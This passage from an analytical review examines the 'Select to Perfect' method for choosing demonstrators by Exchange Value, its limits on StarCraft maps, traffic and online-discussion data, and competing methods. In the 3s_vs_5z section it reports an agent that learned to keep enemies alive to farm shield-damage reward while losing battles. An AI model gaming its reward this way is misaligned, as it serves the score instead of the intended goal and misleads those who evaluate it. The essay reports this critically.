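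The same map, 2s3z, is also easy. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, a revision of the benchmark that Foerster also co-wrote, trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's number. With one of the two training algorithms, these policies did as well on 2s3z as policies with full observations. An agent can play the map well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. A cloned policy that does well on 2s3z may therefore have memorised a good sequence without learning how a good agent responds to new situations.

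Scores on the 3s_vs_5z map are hard to interpret. Three Stalkers can't withstand five Zealots at close range, so they must shoot, retreat and shoot again. The reward counts damage to enemies, and the Zealots' shields recover when nobody hits them. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight reimplementation of the benchmark, explains that scores should run from 0 to 20 but that this recovery can push them higher. *Select to Perfect* reports one average score of 20.31 on this map.

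A small excess like that could come from shields recovering during an ordinary long fight, or from agents that exploit the rule. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an algorithm trained on 3s_vs_5z first learned to win almost every battle, then learned to keep the enemy alive because that earned more reward. Its average reward rose quickly while its win rate fell. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same cycle of letting shields recover and damaging them again. If some of the 200 agents had learned this trick, they would correctly receive high Exchange Values for raising the score, and EV2BC would clone them. The win rate, which Samvelyan and colleagues recommend as the main measure, would show whether a policy that scores above 20 was winning its battles.

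Of the three maps, 6h_vs_8z is the best test of the method. All six units are of the same type, so the agents can replace one another. Ellis and colleagues list it among the four maps on which their blind policies failed to learn anything good, so a clone has to respond to what it sees. As with the shared resource, a larger team gives individual selection more room to help but makes each agent's value harder to estimate. The method therefore depends more here on sorting the agents correctly by their behaviour.

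## What the method would need on human data outside games

*Select to Perfect* motivates its method with two uses outside games. In one, an AI driver would learn from traffic records scored by the number of incidents, copying only people who are unlikely to cause any. In the other, the data are social-media threads scored by whether the conversation turned hostile. The experiments include neither use. Their only human data come from the cooking game, where two players share one goal and do the same job, and the score is built into the game.

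Consider traffic. A city that wants to train an AI driver could cut the footage from its junctions into one-minute episodes, count the incidents in each, and note which drivers appear. It would then estimate an Exchange Value for every driver and clone those above a threshold. (It would also have to reconstruct what each driver could see, since a policy acts on the view from the car and not the view from the camera.)

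### Scoring the traffic

The city first needs a score that measures what it cares about, and its choice of score affects which drivers rank highest. In its review of crash research, *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* reports that crashes are more frequent in cities but more severe on highways and in rural areas. A score that counts crashes would therefore favour people who drive mostly in the country, while one that weights crashes by how badly people are hurt could favour people who drive in town.

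Crashes are also rare. Suppose a reckless driver has a crash in one episode out of 1,000 on average, and a careful driver in one out of 10,000. After 1,000 episodes each, the reckless driver has a 37% chance of having had no crashes, compared with 90% for the careful one. The city could get a more frequent signal by counting harsh braking and speeding, which the same review lists as indicators of risk. Harsh braking is ambiguous, because a careful driver may brake hard to avoid a reckless one. The Exchange Value is well suited to this problem because, although the braking counts against both drivers in that episode, their other episodes show which of them it tends to happen around.

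Even a good count of incidents leaves out most of what makes someone a good driver. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the desired value function may cover only part of the desired behaviour, such as safety. They treat it as a guardrail and rely on imitation for the rest. This is reasonable, because a system trained only to minimise incidents might learn not to drive at all, whereas a clone does roughly what a selected person did, and that person was driving to get somewhere. The selection can still favour people who dawdle or block others if the score ignores delay.

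### A careful driver on dangerous roads

The Exchange Value compares the groups that include a driver with the groups that don't, so anything else that differs between the two sets also affects the result. "Select to Perfect" assumes that groups form at random, which would remove such differences on average. But drivers choose where and when they drive, so their groups don't form at random and the differences can remain.

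The four drivers in the first example, A to D, cause 0, 0, 1 and 3 incidents per trip. Suppose A commutes through a badly designed junction that adds two incidents to every episode, whoever is driving. A camera there films every pair that includes A, and a camera at a safe junction films the other pairs. The scores are now AB −2, AC −3, AD −5, BC −1, BD −3 and CD −4.

| Driver | Incidents caused per trip | Exchange Value, same road for all | Exchange Value, A at the bad junction |
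|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| B | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| D | 3 | −8/3 | −2 |

With a threshold of zero, the trainer clones B and C and discards A, who has never caused an incident. Each extra incident at the junction lowers A's value by 1 and raises everyone else's by a third, so if the junction added more than three incidents, A would rank below D. The data already include every possible pair, so missing groups did not cause this error, and another year of the same footage would not fix it.

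The obvious correction is to compare each episode with the average for its junction. This raises A's value only to 0, because nobody in the data drives through the bad junction without A, so the city can't separate A's effect from the junction's. C gets 4/9 and still ranks above A. The city would need footage of A at other junctions, or of other drivers at A's junction without A.

Accident statistics include a real example of this. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, studied driver deaths in the United States from 2002 to 2012. Per mile driven, men aged 70 and over had 1.73 times the fatal crash risk of men in their sixties, and for women the ratio was 2.08. But older people tend to avoid highways and do more of their driving on urban streets, which have more junctions per mile. Adjusting for this lowered the ratios to 1.09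 and 1.22.

Per mile, men in their twenties had 2.07 times the risk of men in their sixties, not far above the figure for men over 70. Adjusting the denominator raised the ratio for men in their twenties to 2.72 and made men over 70 look hardly more dangerous than men in their sixties.

The adjusted figures are also uncertain, because Rolison and Moutari had no direct record of which roads people used. They multiplied each group's number of trips by its average minutes per mile, treating slow travel as a sign of urban roads. A city's cameras would at least record the road, though the review of crash research also links risk to the time of day, the weather, the type of vehicle and how well the driver knows the area.

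Correcting for the road doesn't help when people have different roles on it. The method assumes that any agent can take any other's place, but a lorry driver can't take the place of a cyclist. The trainer could compare lorry drivers only with each other, but each comparison would then use fewer episodes. The method would have both problems with an online moderator who joins threads only after a quarrel has started. It would probably rate the moderator among the most harmful participants, even if those threads would have gone worse without one.

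### The same person on a bad day

An Exchange Value is a single number for a person, so it is most useful if the person behaves much the same from one episode to the next. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence on this for online threads. Workers on Mechanical Turk took either an easy quiz or one too hard to finish in time, were told how they had done, and then joined a discussion of a news article. For some of them, the discussion began with three abusive comments.

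With the easy quiz and civil comments, 35% of the workers' posts were trolling, which the study defines broadly to include swearing and personal attacks. The hard quiz alone raised this to 49%, abusive comments alone to 47%, and the two together to 68%. The researchers assigned workers to the conditions in rotation, so the groups should have contained much the same mix of people. Even so, Exchange Values computed from such threads would be lower for some people because they had seen abusive comments.

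Cheng and colleagues also analysed over 16 million posts on CNN.com. A user's mood, inferred from their recent posts elsewhere, and the state of the discussion together explained trolling better than the user's history did. A quarter of the posts flagged for abuse came from users with no earlier flagged post. The rest came from users who had one, so selecting people would still remove some abuse, although frequent posters have more chances to be flagged. A trainer who cloned the users with high Exchange Values would also clone what those users wrote on bad days.

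Anonymous data would ease this difficulty. If each identifier covers only one episode, the method no longer assumes that a person behaves the same way across episodes. It groups appearances by behaviour, so a person's calm and angry appearances can end up in different clusters. A trainer could even discard known identities for this reason. But the results would then depend on the clustering, which was least accurate for agents who appeared only once. Franzmeyer and colleagues list the assumption of consistent behaviour as a subject for future work.

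### Selecting people or selecting actions

EV2BC accepts or rejects all of a driver's records together, so rejecting D also discards the ordinary steering and braking between D's incidents. For future work, the paper proposes finer-grained assessment and better use of undesirable data, such as training policies to avoid the bad actions.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) works at this finer level, labelling each action in a demonstration as good or bad. When it has no separate set of expert demonstrations, it keeps only sequences with a minimum number of consecutive good actions, which ranged from 2 to 10 in the tests. Requiring longer runs gives cleaner data but less of it. A similar filter could keep D's uneventful driving and drop A's lapses. But someone must first judge each action, and group scores are attractive because such judgements are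 often unavailable.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides credit among the members of a team, again at the level of actions. Each agent can take the action proposed by a cloned policy or the one proposed by its own reinforcement-learning policy. Critic networks score combinations that differ in one agent's action, so the difference in scores isolates that agent's contribution. This resembles the Exchange Value, except that it swaps one action instead of one person. However, these agents practise in the environment while they learn. A city could do the same only with a simulator good enough to show what would have happened if one driver had braked.

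### Using the values to judge people

A number that the city computed to choose demonstrators could easily be used for other purposes. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that Exchange Values, like Shapley values, could be misused if someone builds them into a system that judges the individuals concerned. They note that discrimination on protected attributes is generally unlawful, and they expect the benefits of safer AI to outweigh the risk.

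The errors described above make the warning more pressing. When EV2BC wrongly rejects driver A, the trainer loses some good demonstrations, but an insurer who used the same values would charge A more than C. Discrimination law would give A little help, because a commuting route is not a protected attribute. Exchange Values sum to zero, so unless all drivers are equal, some score below zero however well everyone drives. With EV-Clustering, a driver's value also depends on how well other drivers with similar habits have done.

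Such errors can harm people. According to Rolison and Moutari, screening at licence renewal in the United States discourages some unimpaired older drivers from renewing, and the loss of mobility harms their health and well-being.

### Filtering without identities, and without scores

Literature searches found no replication of the experiments and no later work that uses Exchange Values directly. In the only later paper they found that discusses the method, Lei and colleagues object that *Select to Perfect* assumes a cooperative setting and needs reward information.

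Their own method, STRIL, filters records of competitive two-player games without knowing who the players are. A neural network learns to predict each player's next action from what the player sees and a short list of numbers specific to that record. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions, so the numbers come to describe the player's strategy. The method assumes that a player keeps the same strategy throughout a game but may change it between games.

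STRIL then rates the records in one of two ways. The Randomness Indicator adds up how unpredictable a player's actions were, on the hypothesis that worse players act more randomly. It needs no rewards. The Exploited Level estimates how heavily a strategy loses when it loses. It uses the results of 5% of the records and how similar the other strategies are to the ones in those records. An ordinary imitation method then trains on the best-rated records.

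Lei and colleagues scored each trained policy against whichever demonstrator it did worst against. A score of 1 means that it won every game and −1 that it lost every game. For behaviour cloning, the results were:

| Records used | Two-player Pong | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.832 | −0.353 |
| Filtered by Randomness Indicator | −0.613 | 0.255 |
| Filtered by Exploited Level | −0.343 | 0.471 |
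| Best demonstrator only | −0.044 | 0.407 |

The gains are large, but each figure averages only three runs, and the researchers tuned the cut-off for each model and game. Filtering made little difference in Connect Four when they combined it with ILEED, an imitation method that already estimates each demonstrator's expertise.

The Randomness Indicator would be risky in traffic because it favors predictable behavior, and a driver who speeds through every amber light is perfectly predictable. Lei and colleagues take the indicator's hypothesis from earlier work, but they object to that work on the grounds that random play is optimal in rock-paper-scissors.

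The objection about rewards is fair, because EV2BC can't work without scores. The objection about cooperation is too broad. EV2BC needs a score for the group, but its members can have different goals, as drivers at a junction do. It does fail in a zero-sum game if the score is the players' total winnings, because every group then scores zero and so every Exchange Value is zero.

*MisoDICE* (NeurIPS 2025) handles data from cooperative teams that lacks scores. It samples pairs of team trajectories and has a language model, such as GPT-4o, choose the better one based on details such as the units' health, positions and actions. Because the model makes mistakes, a reinforcement-learning method called O-MAPL uses all the choices together to learn a reward for each situation and joint action. MisoDICE then ranks the trajectories by total reward and takes the top ones as the expert set. The imitation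 stage also uses the remaining data, giving more weight to joint actions that lead to expert-like play.

*MisoDICE* gives every member of a team the same weight at each moment, so it selects good teams and good moments but not individual members. A weak player in a strong team can therefore still be imitated, as driver C was under Group-BC.

The test data for each task combined 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones. On 6h_vs_8z, the StarCraft map with six interchangeable units, *MisoDICE* averaged 8.7 points, against 7.4 for the best of three versions of behaviour cloning. Across the tasks, results were best when about 200 trajectories went into the expert set, which matches the real number and suggests the ranking worked well. But each trajectory was labelled expert or poor as a whole, so the tests were not designed to include good players beside bad ones. Selecting whole teams may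 be enough for data like this.

The *MisoDICE* preprint doesn't cite *Select to Perfect* or compare its method with EV2BC, so its results don't show which method would do better on mixed teams. The two methods could be combined, with a language model scoring the teams and Exchange Values dividing the scores among the members. In traffic, the model might rank episodes by how dangerous they looked, even when nobody crashed. That ranking would need its own test, because the language model could not give useful comparisons on a benchmark of simulated robot control, where *MisoDICE* used a rule-based judge instead.

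### Before imitation or after it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people want, and they must choose when to bring human preferences into training. *Select to Perfect* contrasts its approach with work by Korbak and colleagues (2023), who built preferences into the pretraining of language models, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Both methods act before the model has learned unwanted behavior, but a piece of text can have its own score, while EV2BC starts from scores that several people share.

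A trainer can also imitate everyone and then correct the result. Tian and Goel take this approach in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment of Multi-Agent Motion Generation Model with Implicit Feedback*, with a model that generates the movements of several agents at once, as in traffic. They argue that a model trained to predict the next step of a demonstration often behaves in ways people don't prefer, and they use feedback implicit in the demonstrations to correct it. This approach keeps the variety of the full dataset, including how D handles ordinary situations. A trainer could also apply it to a policy trained with EV2BC.

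Neither approach shows how other people will respond to the trained system. *Matching multiple experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr) gives examples of games in which others can adapt to a policy and exploit it, even if it exactly matches the experts' recorded behaviour. Footage of courteous drivers shows how people treat them today. If a fleet of AI cars always gave way, other drivers could learn to cut in front of them, and an Exchange Value computed from the old footage would not measure how courteous drivers cope with that.
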